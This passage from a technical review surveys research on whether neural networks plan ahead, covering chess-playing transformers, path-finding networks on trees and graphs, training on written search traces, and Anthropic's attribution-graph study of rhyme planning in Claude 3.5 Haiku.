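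The championship network's internal board is less accurate, and its predictions are inconsistent when different move sequences lead to the same board, so some of this influence may be noise. Even a real strategic influence needn't involve future moves, since a rule such as "take a corner when you can" depends only on the present board. Li and colleagues did not look for later moves in the network's activations. Chess-GPT, a network trained on written lists of human chess moves, allows a better test because it learned from a much larger record of purposeful games.

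## Chess models trained on human games

The Othello network trained on championship games could have learned strategy from them, but its internal representation of the board was poor. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that it had seen too few games. He trained a chess network on 16 million games between people on Lichess, 120 times as many as the Othello network had seen.

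### Chess-GPT

Chess-GPT takes a game as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and predicts the next character. Its input doesn't include a board, the rules or the players' ratings. The larger of its two versions has 16 layers and 50 million parameters. Its moves are legal 99.8% of the time, and it scored 64% against Stockfish's weakest setting, which plays at about 1300 Elo. Each of 100 sampled games had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so the model wasn't replaying memorised games.

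Karvonen trained a linear probe for each square to predict which piece, if any, stands there. The best probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 74.7% for probes trained on a network with random weights. An accuracy of 99.6% means about one wrong square in every four boards (64 × 0.004 ≈ 0.26 per board).

Karvonen tested whether the network uses this internal board by deleting pieces from it, much as Nanda and colleagues had erased discs in Othello-GPT. If the network was about to move a pawn from c2, he subtracted the direction for "my pawn on c2". He then sampled five moves and checked them against a board without that pawn. The share of legal moves rose from 40.5% to 92.0%, because the network mostly stopped moving the missing piece. The edit also blurred the network's representation of other pawns, which may explain some of the remaining errors. Training on records of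 human play can therefore produce a usable world model, at least when there are enough games.

Human games also differ in quality, and a network can predict a move better if it knows how strong the player is. Another probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on a random network. Karvonen then averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. Adding this "skill vector" to the activations should make the network play as if the players were stronger, and subtracting it should do the opposite. He tested both over 5,000 games against weak Stockfish:

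| Starting position | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The second row shows how imitation can make a network play below its ability. Twenty random moves look like the work of very weak players, and the skill probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill. The network then predicts the poor moves that such players would make. Adding the skill vector multiplies its score by 2.6 without further training, so the network already had much of the ability. The experiment doesn't show whether the network looks further ahead when the vector is added.

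### Setting the rating directly

Maia-3, a family of networks from Monroe and colleagues, receives both players' ratings as input, so nobody has to find a skill vector first. Training produces two lists of 128 numbers, one for a rating of 0 and one for a rating of 5000. The network represents any rating k between them as a mixture:

e_k = γ · e_weak + (1 − γ) · e_strong, where γ = (5000 − k) / 5000

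A rating of 1500 is represented as 70% weak and 30% strong, and a rating of 2500 as half of each. The input for each square includes both players' mixtures and the pieces on that square in the current position and the previous seven positions.

Maia-3 was trained on Lichess blitz games, which the team sampled equally across skill levels. It was also trained to predict who won each game, so, like Leela, it wasn't trained purely by imitation. On 884,049 positions from other games, the largest version, with 79 million parameters, predicted the player's actual move 57.1% of the time. The previous best was 55.9%, by Allie, a network with 355 million parameters that used an external search. No predictor could get close to 100%, because players with the same rating choose different moves in the same position.

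Without its search, Allie scored 55.7%, so explicit search added only 0.2 percentage points. A network evidently gains much less from search when predicting human moves than when trying to win games. Maia-3's accuracy improved substantially when it received earlier positions as well as the current one. Monroe and colleagues had expected this because people form plans, which their recent moves may reveal. But a network can learn that a certain move often follows another without representing the plan behind them.

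### Removing attention heads at different ratings

The rating input lets researchers compare strong and weak play in one network with fixed weights. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) made this comparison in the 23-million-parameter Maia-3, which has eight layers (numbered 0 to 7) of 16 attention heads each. Litman removed one head at a time at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500 and measured how much the score (logit) of a particular move changed.

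He summarised the results as a "causal centre of mass". If m_ℓ is the total size of the changes from removing each head in layer ℓ, then

centre of mass = Σ ℓ · m_ℓ / Σ m_ℓ

Suppose only three heads matter, in layers 2, 5 and 7. At a low rating, removing each one changes the score by 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1 respectively, so the centre (the average layer, weighted by these changes) is 3.0. At a high rating, the changes are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, and the centre moves to about 4.3, although the head in layer 2 matters as much as before.

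The main test positions contained forks, moves that attack the king and queen at once and so win the queen. Litman used forks that were the network's first choice at every rating. Between ratings of 700 and 2500, the centre moved 0.88 layers deeper for knight forks and 0.52 to 0.55 layers deeper for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. It moved deeper at each of the 18 steps between those ratings. On a second measure, based on the logit lens, the fork's score also took more layers to reach 75% of its final value at higher ratings.

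More layers allow a longer chain of dependent steps, so we would expect this result if the network calculated more at higher ratings. Litman notes that stronger human players also plan further ahead. But recognising a complicated pattern may also take several layers.

Three of Litman's results are easier to explain if the network learned better patterns than if it learned to calculate more deeply. First, the centre also moved deeper for moves that need no calculation. For blunders that leave a piece to be captured, it moved by 0.21 to 0.32 layers, even as the network became less likely to play them. Part of the shift is therefore unrelated to tactics.

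Second, the shift didn't grow with the length of the solution. Litman took puzzles from Lichess and measured how much further the centre moved for the solution than for the best other move in the same position:

| Type of puzzle | Extra shift, in layers |
|---|---|
| King-and-queen fork by a knight (Litman's own set) | 0.51 |
| Mate in one | 0.15 |
| Mate in two | 0.10 |
| Mate in three | 0.12 |
| Long solution without mate | 0.10 |
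| Sacrifice | 0.01 |

The differences between the mates are within the margin of error, and the figure for sacrifices, where the evidence of look-ahead in Leela was strongest, is indistinguishable from zero. These results count against the idea that a higher rating makes Maia-3 calculate further, but not decisively, because if the network can't work out a mate in three at any rating, the length of the mate would make no difference.

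Third, the heads that gain influence seem to be specialised. A head in layer 2 contributes roughly the same amount to forks at every rating. Two others, in layers 5 and 7, become four to eight times more influential as the rating rises, and account for 30% of the total effect on knight forks at 2500. The head in layer 5 links valuable pieces to squares from which a knight could fork them. A network can recognise this pattern from the current board.

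Litman's earlier post *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3* (2026) illustrates why even this interpretation needs care. In the smallest Maia-3, one head that looked like a fork detector in fact helped evaluate knight moves in general. Removing it lowered the scores of knight forks by 2.78 on average, while removing any other head in the same layer changed them by at most 0.14. However, its removal hardly affected pawn forks, and it raised the scores of bad knight moves that threaten nothing by 0.78, which shows that one of the head's main effects was to suppress pointless knight moves.

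*Playing Dumb* offers more evidence that a higher rating changes how a network uses patterns it already has. The study used over a million positions in which the older Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating but plays the best move at higher ones. Probes for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, were about 96% accurate at every rating. The researchers retrained only the final layer, separately for each of 71 concepts. This raised the share of best moves in the lowest band, below 1200, from 14.4% to 82.8%. When they trained that layer only on activations from the highest rating, the share in the lowest band still reached 80.0%.

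A single linear layer can't work through a line of moves, so the information needed to choose the better move must already have been present at low ratings. That information might include the results of some calculation, but all 172 concepts describe the current board, and the study leaves multi-move planning to future work. Given this and Litman's results, the stronger play more likely comes from better use of patterns than from look-ahead, though neither study rules out look-ahead.

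### Outplaying every player in the data

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) showed that a network trained to imitate chess players can play better than all of them. The researchers trained networks with 50 million parameters on the text of Lichess games, keeping only games by players rated below a limit. The networks with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, but the network with a limit of 1500 did not surpass the players in its data.

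The two successful networks beat their sources only at low sampling temperatures. The temperature controls how a network chooses a move from its probabilities. At a temperature of 1, it picks each move with the probability it assigned to that move. Near 0, it almost always picks the most probable move.

Zhang and colleagues prove why a low temperature is necessary in a simplified setting, where k players contribute equally to the data and all face the same positions. A perfect imitator learns the average of their move probabilities. If R(fᵢ) is the average reward that player i earns, the imitator's reward at a temperature of 1 is

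R = (1/k) Σᵢ R(fᵢ)

A model that samples moves as often as the players it imitates would play them can only match the average of those players, so it can't outperform the best one. This limit doesn't apply if the model always chooses the most probable move, because that amounts to taking a vote among the players.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each face the same three positions, and each blunders in a different one:

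| Position | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Network's probability for the right move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blunder | Right | Right | 2/3 |
| 2 | Right | Blunder | Right | 2/3 |
| 3 | Right | Right | Blunder | 2/3 |

Each player is right in two positions out of three. A network that samples at a temperature of 1 also averages two out of three, but at a temperature near 0 it gets all three right. If Ben also made Ana's blunder in position 1, most of the players would be wrong there, and the network would get only two right even at the low temperature, no better than Ana or Cleo. The players' mistakes have to differ enough for the right move to be the most common one.

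This example does not require search. A table that counts how often players chose each move and returns the most common one would do just as well. It would contain no representation of the position after the move or of the opponent's reply.

The right move doesn't need a majority if the mistakes are scattered widely enough. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on invented facts from 100 simulated experts, each of whom was right about only 20% of them. The model answered over 80% of questions correctly because the wrong answers were split among many alternatives. Abreu and colleagues point out that real people often share misconceptions, which voting can't remove. A model may still outperform its sources if people write more about what they know, or if it can combine facts that no single person knew all of.

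In games by the network limited to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move. Much larger gains in a few positions drove the improvement, which fits the explanation that voting mainly removes occasional blunders.

The evidence that a lack of diversity held back the third network is weaker. Zhang and colleagues measured how varied the players' moves were in common positions, and found the least variety in the dataset limited to ratings up to 1500. But this compares only three datasets, and variety isn't quite what the theory requires. If two thirds of players find the right move and one third make the same blunder, their moves are exactly as varied as if the proportions were reversed, but voting helps only in the first case.

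Real chess also differs from the table of counts because most positions after about the first 15 moves occur only once. The network has to generalise from similar positions, which it could do by recognising patterns or by looking ahead. Zhang and colleagues claim only that their network removes errors, and say they have no evidence of new abstract reasoning. A network that plays better than the people it learned from may still search, but its results alone are not evidence that it does.

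### The missing test

No one appears to have published a repeat of Jenner and colleagues' future-move experiments on a network trained only on human games. That test is needed because people search far less thoroughly than the search algorithm Leela was trained to imitate.

Maia-3 would be convenient to test because, like Leela, it has one token per square. An experimenter could take puzzles that Maia-3 solves at several ratings, patch the activations at the target square of the third move, and measure how far the probability of the first move falls. If the fall grew with the rating while patches on other squares had little effect, stronger play would depend more on information about a future move. To isolate imitation, the experimenter would also need a version trained without game results. Chess-GPT doesn't have a token for each square, so the experimenter would need to find the later move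 in its activations with a probe and then edit the activations to remove it.

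## Small transformers trained to find paths

Route-finding in a small graph, a set of nodes joined by one-way edges, is easier to study than chess. In chess, researchers have to guess what calculation a network might be doing before they can test for it. In a small graph, a few lines of code can find every correct route, so researchers know which procedures would work and can check whether a network has learned one of them. They can also generate as much training data as they like and control what it contains.

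### Climbing a tree from the goal

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer with one attention head per layer on trees of 16 nodes. Every node except the root has one parent, and none has more than two children. The input lists the edges in random order, followed by the goal, which is always a leaf (a node without children), and then the root. The network has to write the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time. After training on the correct paths for 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones. Memorisation can't explain this, because there are about 2 × 10²⁰ such trees.

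A route down from the root requires a choice at every fork. A route up from the goal requires none, since each node has only one parent, and this is the route the network uses. Take a tree with these edges:

A→B, A→C, B→D, B→E, C→F, C→G, F→H, F→I

The root is A and the goal is H, three edges below it. To predict the first step, the network works as follows:

| Layer | What the attention head copies | Chain at the last token |
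|---|---|---|
| 1 | The start of each edge to the token for its end, and the goal to the last token | H |
| 2 | The start of the edge that ends in H | F, H |
| 3 | The start of the edge that ends in F | C, F, H |
| 4 | The start of the edge that ends in C | A, C, F, H |

The chain has now reached the current node, A, so the next step is C, and layers 5 and 6 have no more climbing to do. The network writes C and starts again from H in a new forward pass. This time it only has to climb as far as C, and the next step is F.

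Probes support the first row of the table. Before layer 1, a linear probe reading the token for an edge's end can hardly identify the edge (an F1 score of 0.11 out of 1), and after layer 1 it does so perfectly. To test the later rows, the team used causal scrubbing, a stricter form of activation patching. If the head in layer 3 supplies only the node two edges above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node in that place. The researchers therefore swapped such outputs and measured how much of the network's performance survived:

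recovered share = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

L_model is the network's ordinary loss, L_scrubbed is its loss after the swap, and L_random is the loss from guessing uniformly. If these were 0, 0.1 and 2.8, the recovered share would be 96%. Brinkmann and colleagues recovered close to 100% for paths of up to five edges. Unlike ordinary patching, this test shows that hardly anything in the head's output matters on these paths except the node it is supposed to carry.

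The network therefore looks ahead. It also plans in the sense defined earlier, because it starts from a fixed target and picks the step that leads there. It doesn't need to search, because there is only one way up the tree.

### Goals more than five edges away

Layer 1 joins the edges, which leaves five layers to chain back from the goal toward the current node. If the goal is more than five edges away, the chain stops before it reaches the current node. The network still gets most of these cases right because it has two other mechanisms.

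One mechanism uses tokens that carry no information the task still needs, such as commas, as working memory. While the last token's chain climbs from the goal, the network builds chains from other nodes at these tokens. The late layers then join chains that overlap. If the last token holds B→C→G and a comma holds A→E→B, joining them gives a route from A to G. Because these tokens come before the goal in the input, the network can't use the goal to choose which chains to build there. When the team replaced the activations at these tokens with those from another tree, predictions didn't change for goals up to four edges away and hardly changed for goals five edges away, but they were substantially damaged for more distant goals.

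The other mechanism is a rule of thumb in the last two layers, which raise the probability of the current node's children unless they are leaves. This works well on long paths, since a path of ten edges uses 11 of the 16 nodes and leaves only five for side branches, many of which end after one node. Measuring accuracy alone would not show where the model stops climbing the tree and starts relying on this rule.

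The analysis covers only inputs that list the edges from the leaves up to the root, although the team saw similar mechanisms with other orders. *Spectral Journey* (2025) describes transformers that find shortest paths using distances between learned representations of edges, rather than by climbing.

### A star with five arms

The tree network learned to plan from ordinary next-token training, but Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, found that the same kind of training fails on a graph that looks simpler. In their "path-star" graph, d arms of equal length lead out from a central node, and the route runs from the centre to a goal at the end of one arm. Tracing the route back from the goal would solve this puzzle too.

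Suppose five arms extend from the centre S, each with four nodes after S. One arm is S→C1→C2→C3→C4, and the goal is C4. The nodes in the real data have random numbers as labels, so C1's label doesn't show that it is on the same arm as C4.

In training, the network predicts each node of the answer from an input that includes the correct earlier nodes, a method called teacher forcing. When it predicts C2, its input already includes C1. The list contains only one edge out of C1, so the network can copy the node at the other end. It can find C3 and C4 the same way. Only C1 requires look-ahead, because five edges leave S. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the copying a "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues.

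A network that copies perfectly but guesses the arm gives C1 a probability of 1/5 and each of the other three nodes a probability of 1. Its loss is ln 5 (1.61) on C1 and zero on the rest, an average of 0.40 per node. When it is given the correct earlier nodes, it gets 80% of the nodes right on average. When it writes the whole path itself, it succeeds 20% of the time, because a wrong first node leads it down the wrong arm.

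The three networks tested on this five-arm graph got 19.1%, 19.4% and 20.2% of paths right. They scored 48.5% to 49.8% with two arms and 8.1% to 10.3% with ten, so accuracy stays near 1/d, where d is the number of arms. All of them had fitted their 200,000 training graphs perfectly, so they had memorised the first steps of those graphs without learning a rule for finding them. When the researchers supplied the first node of a randomly chosen arm in the five-arm graph, the networks followed that arm to its end at least 99.5% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

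Interference from copying doesn't seem to explain why training fails to reduce the remaining loss on C1, since a network trained to predict only the first node did no better, at 18.9%. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the network needs to learn from predicting the later nodes. To get from C4 to C1, it has to take three correct steps back. If it had ten candidate operations for each step, there would be 1,000 combinations, and training on C1 alone would reward only the one in which all three were right. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the arm. Predicting C3 and C2 from the goal would let the network learn the steps separately, but once it can copy these nodes, it no longer learns anything about working backward from predicting them.

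Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge exceptions to the argument. Short arms leave few combinations to try, and a network already inclined to repeat one operation would not have to find each step separately. This probably explains why the trees were learnable. Their forks occur at many distances from the goal, so a network can learn to choose correctly at forks one edge above the goal and then extend the method to forks farther away. In a star with arms of fixed length, the only fork is always a full arm's length from the goal.

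### Changing what the network has to predict

The simplest fix is to reverse the answer, so that the network writes C4, C3, C2, C1 and S. Because only one edge leads into each node, the network can then solve the whole puzzle by copying. Accuracy on the five-arm star rises to between 99.1% and 100%. This shows that the networks can learn each step back, but reversing the answer also removes any need to look ahead.

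"Teacherless" training keeps the path in its original order but replaces the earlier correct nodes in the input with a meaningless token, so the network must predict the whole path from the graph and goal alone. GPT-2 Large, which had already been trained on ordinary text, reached 99.0%. The two networks trained from scratch scored 0%, because the task was too hard for them to learn without the shortcut. During GPT-2 Large's training, accuracy rose first on the node nearest the goal and last on C1. Bachmann and Nagarajan infer that the network works out the whole path backward before writing the first node, though they did not trace this in its activations.

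*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) provides some of the missing internal evidence from two-layer transformers trained on stars with two arms and three nodes per path. Some learned to predict only the next node, while others had to predict the middle node and the goal together. The attention patterns of the second group show that these networks work backward from the goal, and the same patterns appear in an eight-layer network trained on stars with five arms. Teaching a network to predict further ahead can lead it to learn an algorithm much like the one Brinkmann and colleagues found in a network trained on trees.

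Such training doesn't always work. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), eight-layer networks trained to predict the next four tokens failed on a five-arm star. The only network that solved it perfectly had learned to predict the order of upcoming tokens. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that networks that also learned to predict their own next internal state succeeded on every star tested, while several methods of predicting more tokens did not succeed on all of them. The outcome seems to depend heavily on how a study sets up the extra predictions.

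*Looking beyond the next token* (2025) instead changes the training data by inserting a later stretch of the path as a subgoal. All these methods still train the network on correct paths and give it no reward for reaching the goal. The same correct answers can therefore teach planning or fail to, depending on which parts the network has to predict and what it can see when it predicts them. Failure on the star task does not show a general limit on imitation.

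### Graphs that make search learnable

In a tree or a star, the way back from the goal never forks. Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, used graphs in which a node can have several parents, so a route may fork in both directions. Their networks had to name only the next node on a path to the goal. The team measured the difficulty of each graph by its look-ahead

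L = min(|P|, maxᵢ |Sᵢ|)

where |P| is the length of the path to the goal and |Sᵢ| is the length of another path from the start that doesn't overlap with it. If the goal is six steps away but every wrong branch ends after two, L is 2, because a network can rule out the wrong branches by following them for two steps.

The team trained copies of a six-layer network on three kinds of graph, with up to 41 nodes and 883 million examples. The network trained on randomly generated graphs learned little about long searches. Most of those graphs had a look-ahead of 1 or 2, and the network did badly at 5 even though its training data included such cases. A network trained on star-shaped graphs of varying size did reasonably well on more complicated graphs. The network trained on "balanced" graphs did best and was nearly perfect on all three kinds. The team built these graphs so that every look-ahead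 from 1 to 20 was equally common and simple shortcuts didn't help. When the balanced data stopped at a look-ahead of 12, the network also managed 13 and 14, but nothing longer.

Several differences between the experiments may explain why Saparov and colleagues got positive results on stars when Bachmann and Nagarajan's network couldn't learn the first node, even with nothing else to predict. Saparov and colleagues varied the length of the arms, used thousands of times as many examples, and let every token attend to every other, which a standard language model doesn't do. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) points out that they never tried stars with a standard model.

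### Merging sets of reachable nodes

To solve these graphs, the network appears to store at each node the set of nodes that can be reached from it, and to merge such sets from layer to layer. On a chain from A to I, the set stored at A would grow like this:

| Merge | A's set before | Set it copies | A's set after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | B's: B, C | A to C |
| 2 | A to C | C's: C to E | A to E |
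| 3 | A to E | E's: E to I | A to I |

The network does this for all nodes at once, so the distance covered can double with each layer. By contrast, Brinkmann and colleagues' main chain grows by only one edge per layer. Once the sets are large enough, the right next step is a child whose set contains the goal. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) constructs a transformer that checks this directly by giving each child a score that is positive exactly when the goal lies within a certain number of steps.

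Saparov and colleagues found the merging by changing individual attention weights and recording which ones affected the answer. They then altered the input to see what information each of those weights depended on, and reconstructed the computation for 2,000 graphs. Merging explained almost all of the trained networks' answers, and the method did not find it in an untrained network. Many merges joined smaller sets than they could have. Training on look-aheads of up to 12 never required full doubling, which would explain why the network's reach ended at 14.

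This comes closer to search within a forward pass than anything researchers have isolated in the chess networks. If the network stores the set of nodes reachable from each node, it works out where each branch leads before choosing one. But it only checks whether the goal is in the set, so it never has to compare how good different outcomes are. The sets may instead record the nodes from which each node can be reached. The network could then identify the right step from the goal's set alone, without following the wrong branches.

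### Why larger graphs defeat training

Saparov and colleagues found that training failed more often on larger graphs, even though doubling should give an eight-layer network more than enough reach. For each graph size, they trained 14 copies of the network from different random starting weights, each on 236 million examples. The share of copies that reached 99.5% accuracy on the training graphs fell almost to zero as the graphs grew.

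Larger networks didn't solve the problem. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, they reached a mediocre solution sooner, but did not consistently need less training after that to find the good one. The difficulty therefore seems to lie in discovering the algorithm, since the networks have enough layers to carry it out. Saparov and colleagues do not establish why discovery gets harder. Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument may apply here, because training supplies only the correct next node and does not teach each merge separately. The networks were small, and the researchers leave open whether much larger ones, or training that starts with easy graphs, would succeed.

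### Writing the search out

A network that can write intermediate steps can spread its search for a route over several forward passes. It can try a branch, record that the branch failed and return to an earlier node, using the text as memory. In *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025), a shallow transformer uses intermediate steps to find paths in trees. It first writes the path from the goal to the root and then writes it in reverse.

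Training on such text is still imitation, but the text contains the search as well as its result. Success shows that a network can copy a search procedure, but not that it would develop one internally if it saw only answers. Saparov and colleagues trained three-layer networks to continue a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before backing up to try another. The networks learned this on every graph size tested, but the task became harder as the graphs grew, and using larger networks didn't reduce the total computation.

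*Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used the number game Countdown, in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. To make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44, one solution is 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80 and 98 − 80 = 18. A record of the solution contains only these steps. In one search record for the same problem, the program computes 74 − 44 = 30 and 36 − 24 = 12, leaves this branch to explore several others that fail, then returns to it and computes 30 − 12 = 18.

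The team trained one network on 500,000 correct solutions and an identical one on 500,000 search records, only 57% of which reached the target. The network trained on searches solved 51.27% of new problems, compared with 25.73% for the other. Part of this advantage comes from the extra attempts a written search allows, since the solution-only network could try only one line of calculation. Later fine-tuning that rewarded or selected correct results added five or six percentage points, but this training goes beyond imitation. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) also improves such searches, by inserting correct intermediate steps from known solutions and letting the model continue from there.

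The gains can be much smaller when a network trained only on answers is already good. Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A∗*, trained transformers on mazes and Sokoban puzzles that the search algorithm A∗ had solved. A∗ explores first the positions where the steps taken so far plus the estimated steps remaining are fewest. The search records list each position as the algorithm adds it or finishes with it, along with both numbers. On 200 new Sokoban puzzles, the results were:

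| Parameters | Training text | Solved | Solved in the fewest moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 million | Solutions only | 90.3% | 86.8% |
| 45 million | Search and solution | 92.5% | 90.8% |
| 175 million | Solutions only | 95.7% | 90.0% |
| 175 million | Search and solution | 95.2% | 93.2% |
| 757 million | Solutions only | 96.5% | 92.2% |

Writing out the search helped the networks find the shortest solution, but at 175 million parameters it no longer increased the number of puzzles they solved. It helped more clearly in mazes, especially when the mazes were large or training examples were scarce. Lehnert and colleagues compared only what the networks wrote, so their results don't show whether the networks that wrote only the solution search internally.

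They also trained a network called Searchformer. They had the 45-million-parameter search network attempt each training puzzle 32 times, kept the shortest record that ended in an optimal solution, and trained on those records. After three rounds, Searchformer's searches were 26.8% shorter than those of A∗, and it solved 93.7% of the puzzles optimally. Here too, selecting records by their results provides feedback that plain imitation lacks.

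*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) extended written search to chess, Chess960, Connect Four and Hex. Its base network, with 2.7 billion parameters, learned to track the board and to list moves with the values that game engines gave them. In "external" search, an ordinary program runs a tree search and uses the network to evaluate positions. In "internal" search, the network writes the whole search tree as text, so the term doesn't mean search within a forward pass. In one chess position, the base network favored a move to d6, while the written search found the only winning move, a capture on g6.

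The training trees for internal search were one to three moves deep, with two to five moves considered at each position. The trees are written out as text, which limits their size. A tree three moves deep has up to 39 positions after the first with three moves per position, and up to 155 with five, which was too long to include. Within these limits, play improved as the network searched more. The text contains several continuations, their values and a final choice, so it meets the full definition of search, and a reader can check every step.

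A written record of a search can still omit some of the computation. In the Countdown records, Gandhi and colleagues wrote down which branch the program explored next but left out the estimates it used to choose that branch. A network that continues such a record has to choose the next branch within its forward passes, either by estimating which numbers are closer to a solution or by following patterns in the order of the text.

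## Language models that choose a rhyme before writing the line

A language model writing a rhyming couplet has to choose its own goal, whereas a path-finding network receives its goal as part of the input. If the first line ends in "grab it", the next line must make sense and end in a word such as "rabbit" or "habit". The model could write most of the line and then look for a rhyme that fits. It is planning only if it chooses a word such as "rabbit" early and that choice shapes the rest of the line.

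### How later words train earlier positions

Next-word training can train a model to prepare for later words, even though the model predicts one word at a time. The loss is summed over all the words in a text. When the model predicts the last word of a line, its attention heads copy information from activations at earlier positions, so training that improves this prediction also changes how the model computes those earlier activations.

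Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, make this explicit by treating each position i as if it had its own copy of the weights, θᵢ. If ℓⱼ is the loss on the prediction made at position j, training changes the weights according to the gradient

Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

The terms with j = i improve the prediction at position i itself, while the terms with j > i make that position's activations more useful to later positions. In a couplet, the j > i terms reward the model for computing, at the line break, anything that will make "rabbit" easier to predict several words later.

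Expecting "rabbit" can also help the model predict the words that lead up to it. But Hanna and Ameisen point out that teacher forcing limits this pressure to plan. During training, a model that fails to prepare for "accountant" and predicts "a" is still given the correct "an" as its next input, so it never has to continue from its own mistake.

Activations can also help with later predictions even if they weren't computed for that purpose. In an article about a chess tournament, a model needs to work out the topic to predict the next word, and the topic will still help twenty words later. Wu and colleagues call these activations "breadcrumbs". They call it "pre-caching" when a position computes something that doesn't help with its own prediction, because a later position will need it.

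### Training that ignores the future

To distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs, Wu and colleagues devised "myopic" training, which drops every term with j > i. The model can still read activations from earlier positions, but training no longer adjusts those activations to help with later predictions. If a myopic model does as well as an ordinary one, breadcrumbs are enough. The difference in loss between the two models, called the myopia gap, measures how much pre-caching helps.

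They first built a task that requires preparation. Each position n receives a random number xₙ and a switch that is on with probability p. When the switch is off, the correct answer is simply xₙ. When it is on, the answer is

yₙ = sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

A two-layer network can't easily compute ten sines at once. It can do the task if each position computes the sine of its own number in advance, although that sine is useless for the position's own answer. With p at 0.3, the loss divided by p was 0.003 after ordinary training and 1.03 after myopic training, hardly better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. Even with p at 0.01, when there is less than a 10% chance that any of the next ten positions will need a given sine, the losses were 0.096 and 1.10. Probes confirmed that the ordinary network computes each sine at its own position.

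Next-step training can therefore produce deliberate preparation, but ordinary text seems to demand much less of it. Wu and colleagues trained networks with the 124-million-parameter design of GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million passages:

| Training | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Myopic, but reading the ordinary model's earlier activations | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

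A gap of 0.12 means that the ordinary model gives the correct word about 13% more probability on a typical prediction. Access to earlier positions helps far more, and the myopic model keeps 94% of that benefit. In the third row, a model that can devote each position to predicting the next word improves the loss by only 0.02, so helping later positions makes the ordinary model's next-word predictions only slightly worse.

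The gap grew with model size in the Pythia family of language models, which Wu and colleagues tested from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They conclude that pre-caching is no longer negligible in the largest. However, they started from models that had already had ordinary training, so the myopic training also had to undo any preparation those models had learned. The passages were at most 64 tokens long, which leaves little room for distant goals.

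The distance also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measures how much information a model's activations carry about later tokens before it writes the next one. In one task, the information was mainly about the next few tokens, while in a path-finding task the activations also carried comparatively high amounts about tokens further ahead. Neither this measure nor the myopia gap shows that a model has chosen a target and is writing towards it, because a model can store a value for later use, such as a sine, without having a plan.

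### Tracing a couplet in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic looked for such a target in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. Their paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how the features active on one prompt influence each other and the output.

To build a graph, they first trained an auxiliary network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of Haiku's feed-forward layers using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then ran Haiku on the prompt and built a substitute model from these features. They added an error term to correct the transcoder's errors on that prompt and kept the attention weights fixed at their original values.

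With these quantities fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is the first feature's activation multiplied by the strength of the connection between them. If a "rabbit" feature has an activation of 4 and its connection to a "say rabbit" feature has a strength of 0.5, it contributes 2 to that feature. The researchers worked backwards from the output word in this way, removed connections that mattered little, and grouped related features by hand.

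The substitute model only approximates Haiku, so the result is a hypothesis about Haiku. The substitute also can't explain why an attention head attended to particular tokens. The team therefore tested each graph by changing features in the original model. They say that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published cases are successes.

The researchers gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it replied with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". An important part of the graph was at the line break, before the second line had begun. There, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for both "rabbit" and "habit", which in turn promoted "rabbit" at the end of the second line. The researchers had expected Haiku to improvise, combining rhyme and meaning only when it reached the last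 word.

The "rabbit" features also affected the middle of the line by activating features that prepare for a comparison, which promoted the word "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing the middle of the line to suit "habit". This meets both conditions for dependence described earlier, because the representation affects the later word and the words that lead up to it.

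The team also inserted a target word of its own by suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and adding a feature for "green" taken from another poem. Doing this at the line break made "green" more probable at the end of the line, but doing it at other positions had no effect.

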